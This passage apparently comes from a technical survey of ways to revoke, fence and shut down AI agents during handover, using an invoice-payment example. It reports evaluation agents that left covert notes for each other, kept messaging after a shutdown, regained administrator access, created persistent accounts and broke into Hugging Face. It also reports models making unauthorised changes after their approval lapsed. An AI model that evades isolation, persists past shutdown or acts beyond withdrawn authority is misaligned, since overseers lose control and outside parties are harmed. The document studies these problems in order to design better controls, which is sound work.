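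In Burrows's design, the server can check a request's sequencer against the lock state it keeps in sync with Chubby, or against the most recent sequencer it has seen. With the second method, the server can still accept the old agent's requests until it receives the replacement agent's first write.

Many servers couldn't check sequencers, so Chubby had a fallback called lock-delay. If a lock's holder failed or became unreachable, no other client could take the lock for up to a minute. This is another timeout, so it doesn't protect against a request delayed by more than a minute.

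Kleppmann made the argument to a wider audience in a 2016 article. He pointed out that ZooKeeper, another coordination service, already produces rising numbers that can serve as tokens. Hazelcast's *FencedLock*, a lock in a platform for sharing data between servers, has a built-in token that increases every time the lock gets a new owner. According to Hazelcast's documentation, tokens are useful even if the old owner really has crashed, because the network can deliver the two clients' requests in reverse order.

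The etcd developers, whose database many clusters use for coordination, published two small programs that reproduce Kleppmann's example. Client 1 takes a lock and waits while the user revokes its lease. Client 2 then takes the lock and writes. When client 1 continues and tries to write, the storage program refuses the request.

The instructions have client 2 finish before client 1 resumes, so the demonstration never tests the gap. The storage program also keeps everything in memory. It rejects client 1 with an error stating that its version is "different from" the stored one, not lower. A service that checked only for a difference would also reject B if A had written first, so a handover needs ordered numbers or a separate step that replaces the stored value.

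### The argument about Redlock

Kleppmann's main complaint about Redlock, the majority-based lock for Redis, was that it can't produce fencing tokens. Each Redlock lock comes with a random value, and random values have no order. A counter on one Redis server would disappear if that server failed, and counters on several servers would drift apart, so he thought that generating the numbers would probably take a consensus algorithm. (The documentation of Valkey, a fork of Redis, still uses a random value. It ensures that a client can release only its own lock.)

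Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez, 2016), who designed Redlock, replied the next day. He had a good answer to one of Kleppmann's examples, in which a client pauses while the servers' replies are on their way and wakes up after the locks have expired. Redlock reads the clock before and after it acquires a lock and discards the lock if too much time has passed, so this client would discard its lock. He conceded that Redis should use a clock that nobody can set forwards or backwards. He also granted that the check misses a delay after the second reading, and said, correctly, that every lock with an expiry time has this problem. Kleppmann wants the resource to check a token for this reason.

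Sanfilippo argued that a random value can do the same job. A client writes its value into the resource before it starts work, and later changes the resource only if the value is still there. This stops an old client whose value has been replaced, but not one that has yet to write its value. Suppose A pauses before writing its value, and B writes its own. A then resumes, replaces B's value and pays the invoice. B's payment fails, so the supplier is paid $900 only once, but by the agent that the controller had replaced. With numbers, the service would have refused A's late attempt to replace 8 with 7. Random values are enough if only the controller can write them and none of its own messages can arrive late.

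He also asked why anybody would need a strong lock if the resource can sort out conflicts itself. His objection is mostly right. With a fence at the payment service, no payment can go through under the old epoch, even if the controller guesses wrong about whether A has crashed. The lock, or the controller's decision, only determines which agent does the work.

Sanfilippo's most practical objection was that many of the resources people use locks for can't compare tokens, such as physical objects being moved or somebody else's API. Kleppmann showed that an expiring lock isn't safe without help from the resource. Sanfilippo didn't refute this, but he showed that such help is often unavailable. *The Redlock Algorithm*, a later page on Sanfilippo's site, reports that both agree tokens give stronger guarantees where the resource supports them.

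### A gate for services that can't check epochs

A payment service usually has no field for an epoch, and its customers can't add one. But a company can put its own program, a gate, in front of the service and give the gate the only credential the service accepts. A and B then have to send their payment requests to the gate.

The gate can't combine the epoch check and the payment into one atomic step, because the payment happens at another company. It can combine the check with an entry in its own log:

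1. A sends the gate a request to pay $900, with epoch 7 and the key "invoice-4471".
2. In one atomic step, the gate compares 7 with $E$ and either refuses or logs that it is releasing this payment.
3. The gate sends the payment to the service.
4. When the reply comes, the gate logs that too.

The proof still holds if "release" replaces "payment". After the gate has installed epoch 8, it releases nothing more from epoch 7. A payment that it released just before may be in transit. B can find that payment in the gate's log as an entry without a reply, whereas without the gate B might have no record of it.

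### How SoundGate handles a cancelled run

SoundGate, Khan's remedy for late effects, is a small program, separate from the agent framework, that gives permission for effects but doesn't carry them out. A wrapper around each tool submits the effect to SoundGate and performs it only if the answer is "release". Each submission names the run it belongs to, a key, and whether a person has to approve it. SoundGate then goes through these rules in order:

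1. If the run is cancelled, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this key in this run, refuse.
3. If a person has rejected this effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The controller cancels a run by sending one message. SoundGate then marks the run as cancelled and drops any effects it was holding for approval, so a later approval doesn't release them. A worker thread that survived the framework's own cancellation can keep computing, but the first rule blocks its payment when the thread submits it. If the controller gives each epoch its own run name, cancelling A's run works as the fence.

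SoundGate recognises repeats only within a run. If A paid under the key "invoice-4471" in its run, and B submits the same key in another run, SoundGate releases B's payment as well. Khan chose this so that unrelated runs can't block each other by accident. A fence in SoundGate therefore doesn't stop B from paying the invoice again if A paid it before the cancellation.

The wrapper runs on A's side, so A can still pause after it receives "release" and before it sends the payment. If the controller cancels the run during that pause, SoundGate can't take the release back, and A pays when it resumes on Thursday. Khan states that SoundGate can't recall an effect already in flight at an outside service, and the same seems true of a release held by a paused process. A gate that sends the payments itself doesn't have this weakness, though the gate could also pause.

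### Complete mediation

SoundGate's guarantees hold only for effects that pass through it. The condition that all of them do is called complete mediation, and Khan describes several ways to meet it:

| Method | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Programmers put the wrapper around every tool | Any tool that somebody forgets |
| A program searches the code for unwrapped calls | Calls inside other people's libraries, and calls that the code puts together as it runs |
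| Linux blocks network connections to anything except the gate | Effects that don't use the network, such as a file that another program acts on |
| Linux also restricts files, local connections and shared memory | Any channel the rules leave out, and flaws in Linux itself |

The wrapper is 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool that needs it in a large codebase is much more work. If a tool lacks the wrapper, its effects go through with no sign that something is wrong. If Linux also blocks its connections, the tool fails with an error the first time somebody uses it, which is annoying but safe. Khan tested an unwrapped tool on three channels that don't use the network. Restrictions blocked all three, which were otherwise open to the tool.

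A tool that can connect only to the gate can't contact the payment service even after a release, so another program has to send the payment. This is one more reason to have the gate send it. Giving the gate the only credential also works when A runs on another company's machine, where the controller can't set any Linux rules, because the payment service refuses requests without the credential.

### What Khan verified, and what it costs

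Khan used several formal tools to check the rules by which SoundGate admits effects. One searched every reachable state of a model with four runs and three keys, about 75 million states, and found no violation. Another proved the safety properties for any number of runs and keys. These checks cover only a model of the program, so he also ran the model and the real code side by side on 12 million random operations, and their results never differed. Testing during this work exposed a bug that let SoundGate release the same effect twice.

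The proofs don't cover the wrapper, the operating system, the disk or the network. They also don't show that every effect passes through the gate, or that anyone ever decides on an effect waiting for approval.

Checking whether a run is cancelled takes about 36 nanoseconds. Requesting permission from SoundGate on the same machine takes about 53 microseconds, nearly all of it for communication. In 20 episodes of a customer-service benchmark, each lasting 30 to 40 seconds, SoundGate released all 20 changes the agent submitted, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds.

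A handover needs the slower mode that saves each decision to disk before replying, because otherwise SoundGate forgets its fences when it restarts:

| Mode | Clients at once | Effects admitted per second | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| In memory | 32 | 374,929 | 0.07 ms |
| Saved to disk | 1 | 124 | 9.7 ms |
| Saved to disk | 128 | 11,984 | 6.9 ms |
| Copied to three servers | 1 | 1,019 | 0.4 ms |

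Throughput on disk rises with more clients because one write can save many decisions. The three servers in the last row all ran on one machine. When Khan simulated a 10-millisecond round trip between them, throughput fell to 26 effects per second. That is still far more than one agent needs, and a delay of 20 milliseconds hardly matters for a payment.

Reliability is a bigger problem than speed. When SoundGate is down, the wrapper has to refuse every effect, so no agent can make a payment. In a test with three servers, Khan killed the leader. Another server took over within 1.9 seconds and still refused to repeat an effect released before the crash.

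### Checking authority at the commit point

An epoch covers a whole task, but an agent may need some permissions for only part of one. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, presents Portico, a monitor for coding agents that grants such permissions and takes them back. In one example, an agent has to pass a timeout setting from one file to another:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests.
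2. It asks for the second file. The task's written rules allow this, so Portico issues a handle, a reference that is valid for that file, that kind of action and that epoch.
3. The tests pass, and Portico cancels the handle.
4. The agent tries the handle again, and Portico refuses.

The model still has the file's name in its conversation, but the name alone gives it no access. Portico runs the tests itself. A message from the agent saying it has finished does not end or extend any permission.

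Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that never takes permissions back. Portico refused all 10 attempts to reuse a permission after it had ended, and the other version allowed all 10. This mostly confirms that the software works as designed.

Portico handled one request at a time in these tests. A system that handles several at once can permit an action, end the permission, and then carry out the action anyway. Santos-Grueiro writes that such a system must either put the two events in order or check the handle again immediately before the action takes effect.

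"Immediately before" is still too early if anything can happen in between. CommitGate, from Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), makes the check part of the write itself. In one experiment, a model prepared a change to a support ticket, and the approval for it sat on a separate service. The test program withdrew the approval either before or after the last check that came ahead of the write:

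| Check | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | change made | change made |
| The ticket's version number only | change made | change made |
| The client asks both services again | refused | change made |
| A separate step asks both services again | refused | change made |
| CommitGate, with a reservation | refused | refused |

Each cell represents 15 runs across five models, all with the same result. The version number didn't help because the approval had changed but the ticket hadn't.

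The reservation in the last row deals with the fact that two services can't share one atomic step. The approval service issues a permit for exactly this change, which works once and soon expires, and the ticket service uses it up in the same step as the write. In the experiment, the approval always disappeared before the permit existed, so the approval service refused to issue one. If somebody withdraws the approval a moment later, the permit still works until it expires. With a lifetime of $\tau$ and clocks that are each off by at most $\epsilon$, the change can happen up to

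$$\tau + 2\epsilon$$

after the permit was issued. This is a lease again, only a very short one. With a one-second permit and clocks within a millisecond, the controller would have to wait 1.002 seconds after the last permit. The lifetime can't shrink much further: with 16 clients working on separate tickets across two machines, about 97% of changes finished with a 100-millisecond permit and all of them with 300 milliseconds.

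CommitGate also checks that the permission covers this exact action and that all the evidence belongs together. Suppose a manager approves the invoice at $900, and the supplier then corrects it to $850. A second manager approves the corrected invoice but later withdraws the approval. A service that looks separately for "a live approval" and "an approval of the current version" finds both, although no live approval covers the corrected invoice. CommitGate requires a single approval to pass every test.

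Could the controller just tell A that its authority has ended? Santos-Grueiro tested this too. The instructions told each agent to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, and then one of these facts changed during the task. Out of 36 runs per model, these are the ones that ended with an unauthorised change:

| Model | Agent not told | Agent told |
|---|---|---|
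| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 |

The fifth model, Claude Fable 5, made no unauthorised changes when told, but its provider refused many of the runs. Telling A takes little effort and works well with the stronger models. It can't help when A has already sent the request, as happened in 12 of Qwen's 15 cases.

### The invoice behind a gate

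Suppose the company's gate holds the payment credential and sends the payments itself. The controller installs epoch 8 at 12:10, waits for the confirmation, and then has B read the gate's log. What B finds depends on how far A had got:

| A's payment at 12:10 | What becomes of it | What B finds in the log |
|---|---|---|
| A is paused and hasn't sent it | The gate refuses it whenever it arrives | Nothing, so B can pay |
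| It is on its way to the gate | The gate refuses it | Nothing, so B can pay |
| The gate has released it, but no reply has come | The supplier may or may not get $900 | A release without a result |
| The service has paid | The supplier has $900 | A payment, so B has nothing to do |
| A is paying with a company card number from an old email | The supplier gets $900 | Nothing, so B pays as well |

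In the third row, the fence has worked, but B still can't pay safely because the old agent's payment passed the commit point before 12:10 and may finish at five.

The last row is more dangerous because B finds the same empty log as in the first two. The company can prevent this case only in advance, by keeping card numbers and old passwords out of A's reach and by replacing any payment credential that A had before the gate existed. If A can use a web browser, it can also get around the gate through the supplier's payment page.

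## Closing delegated, scheduled and in-transit work

A fence protects only the service that installs it. By the time the controller replaces A, A may have left unfinished work in several other places, and none of that work needs A to be alive. Zhu and Wang count as carriers not only child processes and delegated tasks but also sessions, credentials, queued messages, timers, retry records and reservations. For the invoice, they might look like this:

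| What A left behind | How it can act without A | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| A helper agent checking the supplier's bank details | It finishes the check and pays | Somebody ends its task and confirms that it ended |
| An access token that A obtained for the helper | Anybody with a copy can use it | The issuer revokes it, or it expires |
| A payment message in a queue | A worker program picks it up and pays | The queue and the worker refuse messages from epoch 7 |
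| A nightly job that retries unpaid invoices | It starts afresh every night | Somebody disables the schedule and ends any run already under way |
| A webhook, a call that another service makes when something happens | An "invoice overdue" notice sets off a payment | Somebody deletes it, or the receiving end refuses epoch 7 |
| A reservation of $900 at the payment service | A worker turns it into a payment | The service cancels it and gives a final receipt |

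Carriers can also create more carriers. Suppose the controller checks the queue at 12:09 and finds nothing from A, then ends the helper at 12:10. If the helper put a payment message in the queue at 12:09:30, the controller has checked the queue and ended the helper but missed the payment. Checking the queue last would have caught this message, but it would miss a new helper if a worker on the queue could start one. The controller has to stop the creation of new carriers before it counts the existing ones.

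### New agents after a halt

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The days before the break-in matter most here. This is the sequence in OpenAI's technical report of August 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart start leaving each other notes in a shared store of software packages |
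| June 27 | An alert leads staff to the agents' message board, and they advise that the run needn't stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI takes the store offline, preserves its storage and revokes the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Newly started agents find another way to leave notes and build a new board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI stops the evaluation and blocks it from running at all |

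(Zhan and colleagues write that OpenAI wiped the store in early July, but OpenAI's own account has it preserving the storage.)

According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. More agents joined as OpenAI launched further batches on July 10 and 11.

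OpenAI revoked the existing agents' credentials on July 5 and then started the new agents itself, so the shutdown hadn't failed. The people in charge of incident response didn't yet know about the board or understand how much the contact between agents mattered. But the effect was the same as if a timer had restarted the old agents. A controller can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If it replaces A for misbehaving and starts B with the same model, task and shared folder, B may well do what A did.

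It isn't clear why the behaviour recurred. OpenAI notes that the agents behind the new board had been trained while the earlier one existed, but doesn't claim that the training caused the behaviour. METR describes an agent that noticed traces of other agents' downloads in the store, so the agents behind the new board may have rediscovered the idea.

On July 19, agents from a different internal model, in a separate run, used material that the earlier activity had left in the store to regain administrator access. In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six groups of containers that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had made, which would have remained even if every agent had been killed.

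Work on the board also didn't depend on any one agent. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent with the same task as the board's founder arrived. The founder gave it a file of notes, and it became the founder's designated successor. METR estimates that this successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. (METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and calls those agents often unreliable, so these figures are approximate.)

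### Two empty queues

Even with creation stopped, work can be between two places when the controller looks. Suppose a queue at one company forwards payment messages to a queue at another:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:10:00 | The first company reports that its outgoing queue is empty |
| 12:10:01 | It sends A's payment message |
| 12:10:02 | The second company reports that its incoming queue is empty |
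| 12:10:03 | The message arrives |

Both reports were true when the companies made them. Asking both companies at the same instant doesn't help, because at 12:10:02 the message is on the network and both queues are empty.

Termination detection is an old version of this problem in distributed computing. It means establishing that every process in a group is idle and that no message in transit could restart one.

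Dijkstra and Scholten published an algorithm for it in 1980. One process starts the work, and every other process stays idle until a message reaches it. In the usual version, the rules are:

1. Each process counts the messages it has sent and not yet had acknowledged.
2. When a message sets a process to work, the process holds back its acknowledgement of that message until it is idle and its own count is zero.
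3. It acknowledges any other message immediately.
4. When the starting process is idle and its count is zero, everything has finished.

Here A starts the work, H is its helper, and P is a program that looks up bank details. The last three columns give each one's count after the event:

| Event | A | H | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives H a task | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H gives P a task | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| H finishes its own part, but its count isn't zero, so it holds back its acknowledgement to A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
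| P sends H a correction, and H starts working again | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H acknowledges the correction immediately | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P finishes and acknowledges H's message | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H finishes and acknowledges A's message | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose P becomes idle just after sending the correction. All three processes are then idle while the correction is still in transit, so a check of the processes alone would miss it. But P's count is 1, so P can't acknowledge H's message. H's count therefore stays at 1, and so does A's. Any working process or message in transit keeps the counts above zero in this way, back to the start.

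In a handover, the controller should be the starting process, since A's count disappears if A crashes. But a crashed A never acknowledges the controller's message, so the controller waits forever. That is safe but unhelpful when the controller is replacing A because A crashed. The algorithm also doesn't cover the nightly retry job, which pays the invoice at two in the morning even though every process is idle and every count is zero at midnight.

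### Counting messages and taking snapshots

Acknowledging every message doubles the number of messages. Mattern's 1987 methods avoid this by having each process keep separate counts of the messages it has sent and received. The controller collects the counts from each process once that process is idle, and compares them.

One round of collecting reports isn't enough. Suppose H is idle at 12:10:00 and reports that it has sent and received no messages. P then sends H a task, and H starts on it and sends P a confirmation. P becomes idle and reports one message sent and one received. The combined totals match, but H is still working on the task.

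A second round, started after the first has ended, solves this. Let $r_1$ be the total received according to the first round, and $s_2$ the total sent according to the second. At a time $t$ between the rounds, let $R(t)$ and $S(t)$ be the true totals. Totals never fall, and nobody can receive a message before somebody sends it, so

$$r_1 \le R(t) \le S(t) \le s_2.$$

If $r_1 = s_2$, all four numbers are equal, and nothing was in transit at $t$. It also follows that no process received anything between its first report and $t$, so every process was still idle. In the example, $r_1$ is 1 and $s_2$ is 2, so the controller has to keep checking.

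The proof requires a network that neither loses nor duplicates messages. If a message is lost, the sent and received totals will never match. A duplicate is more dangerous because the extra receipt can offset a message that hasn't arrived, so the totals match while that message is still in transit.

Chandy and Lamport described another approach, the consistent snapshot, in 1985. One process records its own state and immediately sends a marker to every process it can send to. Each other process does the same when it receives its first marker. If a message from process P reaches process H after H has recorded its state but before P's marker arrives, H records the message as in transit. When a snapshot contains only idle processes and no messages in transit, the work is over, because nothing remains that could restart it.

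The markers work only if messages from one process to another arrive in the order they were sent. Otherwise a marker can overtake a payment message, leaving that message out of the snapshot. Retries and busy queues often change the order. For channels that don't preserve order, Zhu and Wang require a unique number for every message, a log without gaps and a final receipt for each message.

### Closing an epoch at every endpoint

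Termination detection answers a slightly different question from the one a handover raises. A shared helper can keep working for somebody else after A's authority has gone, so the controller doesn't need every process to be idle. And idle processes aren't sufficient, as the nightly job shows. Zhu and Wang therefore track authority instead of activity. For A's epoch 7, their protocol goes like this:

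1. The controller retires epoch 7 in a central ledger. The same transaction freezes a list of endpoints, meaning every runtime, service and channel that A's authority could reach. It also freezes a list of the messages already sent between them under epoch 7. From then on, the ledger refuses to issue, delegate or extend any authority under that epoch.
2. The controller works out which carriers depend on epoch 7.
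3. Each endpoint installs a fence against epoch 7.
4. Each endpoint scans for carriers and gives each a final state. The carrier may have ended, lost every way of causing an effect, or moved to another authority, or the service may have accepted its effect before the fence. Anything the endpoint can't classify stays "unknown".
5. Each endpoint signs a report of its results, including the messages it sent and received.
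6. A verifier combines the reports into a verdict.

The messages have to balance exactly. If $T$ is the frozen list, the rule is

$$\text{messages reported as sent} = T = \text{messages reported as closed}.$$

An endpoint can close a message by accepting it, refusing it at a fence, or letting it expire under an enforced deadline. Accepting a message creates a carrier at the destination, which must also reach a final state. The verifier compares individual messages rather than totals, so a duplicate can't make up for a missing one. In the example of the two empty queues, the first company's report would list A's payment message as sent, and the verifier would look for that message in the second company's report.

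Freezing the list works only if nobody can send a new message under epoch 7 after step 1. The protocol assumes this, which in effect requires every transfer of work between endpoints to go through the ledger as a new delegation. Most existing queues and webhooks probably don't work that way, so somebody would have to build the check.

The verdict depends on what the reports contain:

| Combined reports | Verdict |
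|---|---|
| The helper is still working under epoch 7 | Not-Quiescent |
| The scans are complete, but a message sent at 12:09 has no final state | Not-Quiescent |
| The company that runs the queue hasn't sent a report | Indeterminate |
| One endpoint has signed two reports that contradict each other | Indeterminate |
| The helper is still working, and the queue's report is missing | Not-Quiescent |
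| Every fence is in place, and every carrier and message has a final state | Quiescent |

A known problem takes priority over missing evidence, as in the fifth row, because the controller can act on a running helper at once but must first make a phone call about a missing report. Reports can arrive in any order, and more than once, without changing the result.

A can count as "quiescent" even if it has made a payment. Suppose the controller retires epoch 7 at 12:10:00, and the payment service accepts a queued payment from A at 12:10:02 and installs its fence at 12:10:04. The protocol allows this if the service issues a receipt showing that the payment came before the fence. B can then read the receipt before acting on the invoice.

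A positive verdict also covers only the endpoints on the frozen list, so it would miss activity elsewhere, such as a payment that A made with the card number from the old email. Real lists can be incomplete. On July 23, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the family of models at fault. Six days later, they found another saved version of the model and shut that down too.

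### Work that has another authority

Suppose the helper is checking the supplier's bank details for two tasks, A's invoice and the annual audit. If the controller kills the helper, the audit loses the helper's work. But if the controller leaves it running, the helper may keep using the authority it got from A while appearing to work only on the audit.

Zhu and Wang deal with this by recording the smallest sets of permissions that would each be enough for a piece of work. These two records look similar but mean different things:

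$$\{\{\text{invoice}\},\ \{\text{audit}\}\} \qquad\qquad \{\{\text{invoice},\ \text{audit}\}\}$$

Some of the helper's work needs either the invoice permission or the audit permission, and some needs both. When the controller retires the invoice permission, work that needs both has to end. Work that needs only one can continue, but if the system's record shows that the helper is using the invoice permission, switching it to the audit permission takes a fresh decision.

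The switch happens atomically. The audit permission must still be valid, the remaining work must stay the same, and the helper can't gain new powers. The system then issues a single-use receipt. Changing a label isn't enough to make the switch, and the switch doesn't apply to programs the helper has started.

The new authority can come from a different task, or from a separate, current grant for the same task that doesn't depend on the retired epoch. So a helper halfway through a long search could perhaps finish it for B.

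### The tests, and a related scheme

Zhu and Wang built a working version of the protocol and ran 17 cases, each of which gave the result they had specified:

| What the case tested | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only a cancellation | 2 | late effect accepted |
| Epoch retired, no fence | 1 | late effect accepted; Not-Quiescent |
| Epoch retired, with a fence | 2 | late effect refused; Quiescent |
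| The same, with a restart or an out-of-date process | 2 | late effect refused; Quiescent |
| Work switched to another authority | 1 | work continued; Quiescent |
| Two effects accepted before the fence | 1 | both receipted; Quiescent |
| Unfinished work or a message in transit | 2 | Not-Quiescent |
| A missing fence or an endpoint that gives no evidence | 2 | Indeterminate |
| Misuse of permissions, messages or certificates | 4 | refused |

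They also wrote a checker that shares no code with the main program, and it agreed on all 17 cases. They then altered recorded runs in 44 ways, for example so that a message was sent after the epoch was retired, and recalculated all the digital fingerprints so that the records looked intact. The checker rejected all 44.

This is good evidence that the program follows its design. But the tests never contacted an outside service, and the endpoints were only labels inside one program. Nobody has shown that an ordinary queue or agent host could supply the reports the protocol needs, and several of the stop commands described earlier return much less information.

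Zhu and Wang also discuss a scheme called Bounded Agent Closure. As they describe it, the scheme checks evidence about an agent's authority, running work, commitments and operational state against a written specification of what "closed" means. It doesn't retire an epoch, install fences or collect reports, so it can detect that a queue is unfenced but can't fence it. Zhu and Wang's protocol fits with it fairly naturally, producing the evidence that Bounded Agent Closure checks.

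### Shutdown records

All of these methods depend on knowing what A started. Lu proposes that the environment around the agents keep a record, which the agents cannot change, of all the work each agent starts, delegates or schedules and the permissions used for it. At shutdown, a controller uses the record to end running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also has to disable saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work, and may have to stop work that other agents began because of those instructions or settings.

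Lu gives the example of a task that starts when the agent's regular signal stops. Suppose A sends a signal every minute to a watchdog, a small program that resubmits all unpaid invoices if the signal stops for ten minutes. This is a sensible precaution against crashes, but if the controller kills A at 12:10, the watchdog resubmits the invoice at about 12:20, possibly after B has paid it.

Lu proposes disabling such a trigger before stopping the agent. A fence against epoch 7 would also block the watchdog if it uses A's permission, but not if it logs in with its own password. Either way, the controller must know that the watchdog exists, so the record must include anything triggered by A going silent as well as anything A has running.

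Lu adds that if a service has to keep operating, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops. For the invoice, taking over early is safe only if the payment service already refuses epoch 7.

When the record has gaps, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated tasks to be sure it has stopped all of A's work. Lu's paper proposes design patterns but doesn't report any tests of them.

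### Agents that have already used A's output

A can also do harm through agents that never had its authority. Suppose at 11:50 A writes the wrong bank account into a shared supplier file, and agent C reads the file and prepares to pay a different invoice. Retiring epoch 7 has no effect on C, because C is acting with its own valid permission.

Airlock, by Zhan and colleagues, deals with this case. It works in four stages:

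1. Every machine runs a supervising program. Agents have no device credentials of their own, and their messages, shared data and actions all pass through this program, which logs them in order.
2. A coordinator combines the logs into a graph, with an arrow from each output to every agent that used it.
3. When an alert flags a faulty output, the coordinator follows the arrows forward. An agent counts as tainted if it used the faulty output, or used something from another agent after that agent became tainted.
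4. The coordinator blocks the tainted agents' pending actions.

If an agent doesn't declare which inputs it used, Airlock treats every input the agent received as used. As a result, Airlock sometimes stops healthy work but doesn't miss any recorded contact.

Airlock has two ways to carry out the last stage. Full quarantine pauses every tainted agent and cuts off its access to the outside. The "optimised cut" looks for the least disruptive set of restrictions that stops the faulty data from reaching the actions that need protection. In the example, full quarantine would pause C, while the optimised cut might remove only its permission to pay and let it keep answering questions.

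For the cut, Airlock by default allows 50 milliseconds for planning and 400 for a command to reach its machine, so it doesn't rely on a restriction to stop an action due in less than 450 milliseconds. When time is short, it applies broader holds first. It lifts the extra holds only after every machine has confirmed its restrictions and the coordinator has read each machine's log up to that point.

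Zhan and colleagues tested language-model agents in four real rooms, where the agents read a shared calendar, switched lamps and posted announcements. They corrupted one booking at the point where either the main planner or a single room's agent read it. The 161 runs covered six arrangements of models and included some with no corruption, for comparison. The model that read the corrupted booking always treated it as correct.

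Without containment, the runs with the most-tested model produced 60 wrong actions after the alert, and 20 runs with other models produced 75. With either form of Airlock, there were none. When the error began with the planner, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered, while with the optimised cut, five were answered correctly. In the physical records, all 1,870 lamp changes matched a logged command, and none of the 704 commands that Airlock held back switched a lamp.

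Airlock can stop an agent's actions but can't correct errors already in its memory. In a related test, the alert came 15 seconds after a home assistant started using a wrong schedule. Blocking the schedule at its source still let through an average of 13 wrong lamp commands per run, while both forms of Airlock let through none. But the assistant got none of its 45 answers right under any method, because the wrong schedule was already in its memory. A controller that starts B from A's saved state could pass on an error in the same way.

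The results also depend on whether the alert identifies the faulty output. In the main tests, the test program identified it for Airlock. In 36 other runs, Airlock received only a later symptom and had to trace backwards. It ranked the true source second every time, behind the symptom. Starting from the symptom was enough in some workflows, but in one with several branches it failed in all nine runs because other branches had used the same faulty output.

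Airlock also assumes that the supervising programs, the coordinator and the operating systems are sound, that every relevant message and action passes through them, and that agents aren't trying to evade them. Zhan and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident as a reason for building such a system, but the agents in that incident evaded the controls meant to contain them, and there were far more of them than Airlock can handle. In a stress test with 63 agents, the coordinator fell 52 to 91 seconds behind in reading the logs. It never wrongly declared the fault contained, but harmful actions went through in 21 of 22 runs.

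## Reassigning work whose outcome is unknown

Suppose every fence is in place and nothing that A left behind can start a new payment. B finds one entry for the invoice in the gate's log, showing that the gate released A's $900 payment just before noon and received no reply. The controller still doesn't know whether that payment went through, so the supplier may end up with $1,800 if B pays and nothing if B doesn't.

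### When nothing can settle the question

With some services, no amount of care gets the controller out of this. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADF-EA*, prove it for agents that operate physical devices, and the argument carries over to payments. They compare two histories. In one, the service made the payment and the reply got lost. In the other, the service dropped the request. They assume that:

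- the service doesn't recognise repeated requests and can't undo a payment
- everything the controller can look up is the same in both histories, however long it waits
- a new payment is the only way to pay the supplier if the old one failed, and a duplicate if it didn't
- no outside event settles the matter, such as a complaint from the supplier

No controller can then guarantee all three of these: it never reports the invoice as paid when it isn't, it never pays twice, and it eventually completes the job in both histories.

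1. If the service dropped the request, the controller can't truthfully report the invoice as paid. To complete the job it has to send a new payment at some time, say three o'clock.
2. If the service made the payment, the controller has received exactly the same information by three o'clock. It sends a new payment there too, and the supplier gets $1,800.
3. A controller that never sends a new payment avoids the duplicate, but leaves the supplier unpaid if the service dropped the request.

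Tossing a coin doesn't help, for the same reason as in the argument about silence. A fence was a way out of that argument but isn't a way out here, because A's payment had already passed the commit point. Every policy for such a service gives something up:

| The controller's rule | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Pay again after a day | The supplier gets $1,800 |
| Never pay again | The supplier gets nothing |
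| Mark the invoice as paid and move on | The company's books are false |

Engineers have long known that a caller can't tell whether a failed remote call ran, so Li and colleagues don't present this as a new kind of impossibility. Their list of assumptions is useful because a controller can avoid the impossibility if any of them fails. A payment service that keeps a searchable record breaks the assumption about lookups, and one that recognises repeated keys breaks the assumption about repeats. A complaint from an unpaid supplier can also reveal that a payment didn't go through, though it may take a month to arrive.

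### How a refund turns two payments into three

Most agents work within a budget, and an unknown payment causes trouble there even before anybody retries it. Zhu and Wang give an example in their paper on budgets. Somebody permits two payments, and the controller gives A and B one each:

| Event | Payments made | Payments the ledger shows as left |
|---|---|---|
| The controller divides the budget | 0 | A has 1, B has 1 |
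| B pays an invoice | 1 | A has 1 |
| A sends a payment, and the reply gets lost | 1 | none |
| The controller times out, takes back A's payment and gives it to B | 1 | B has 1 |
| B pays another invoice | 2 | none |
| A's payment goes through after all | 3 | none |

The controller never handed out more than two payments at once, so checking that the agents' shares didn't add up to more than the total would not have caught the error. The controller's mistake was treating a timeout as proof that A hadn't spent its share.

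Zhu and Wang's remedy is a ledger in which every unit of the budget is in exactly one of six places:

$$\text{available} + \text{in transit} + \text{reserved} + \text{quarantined} + \text{spent} + \text{written off} = \text{issued}.$$

Money in transit is on its way from one agent's share to another's, and neither agent can spend it. For a payment, the $900 moves like this:

1. Before A's request goes anywhere, the ledger moves $900 from available to reserved and saves the request in the same step.
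2. Just before the request leaves, the ledger moves the $900 to quarantined.
3. If a valid receipt arrives, the money counts as spent. If the gate proves that it never accepted the request and never will, the money becomes available again.
4. If neither arrives, the $900 stays in quarantine.

If the company has spent $3,100 of a $10,000 budget, the ledger would now show $6,000 available and $900 quarantined. No timeout, crash or change of epoch returns the $900 to the available balance.

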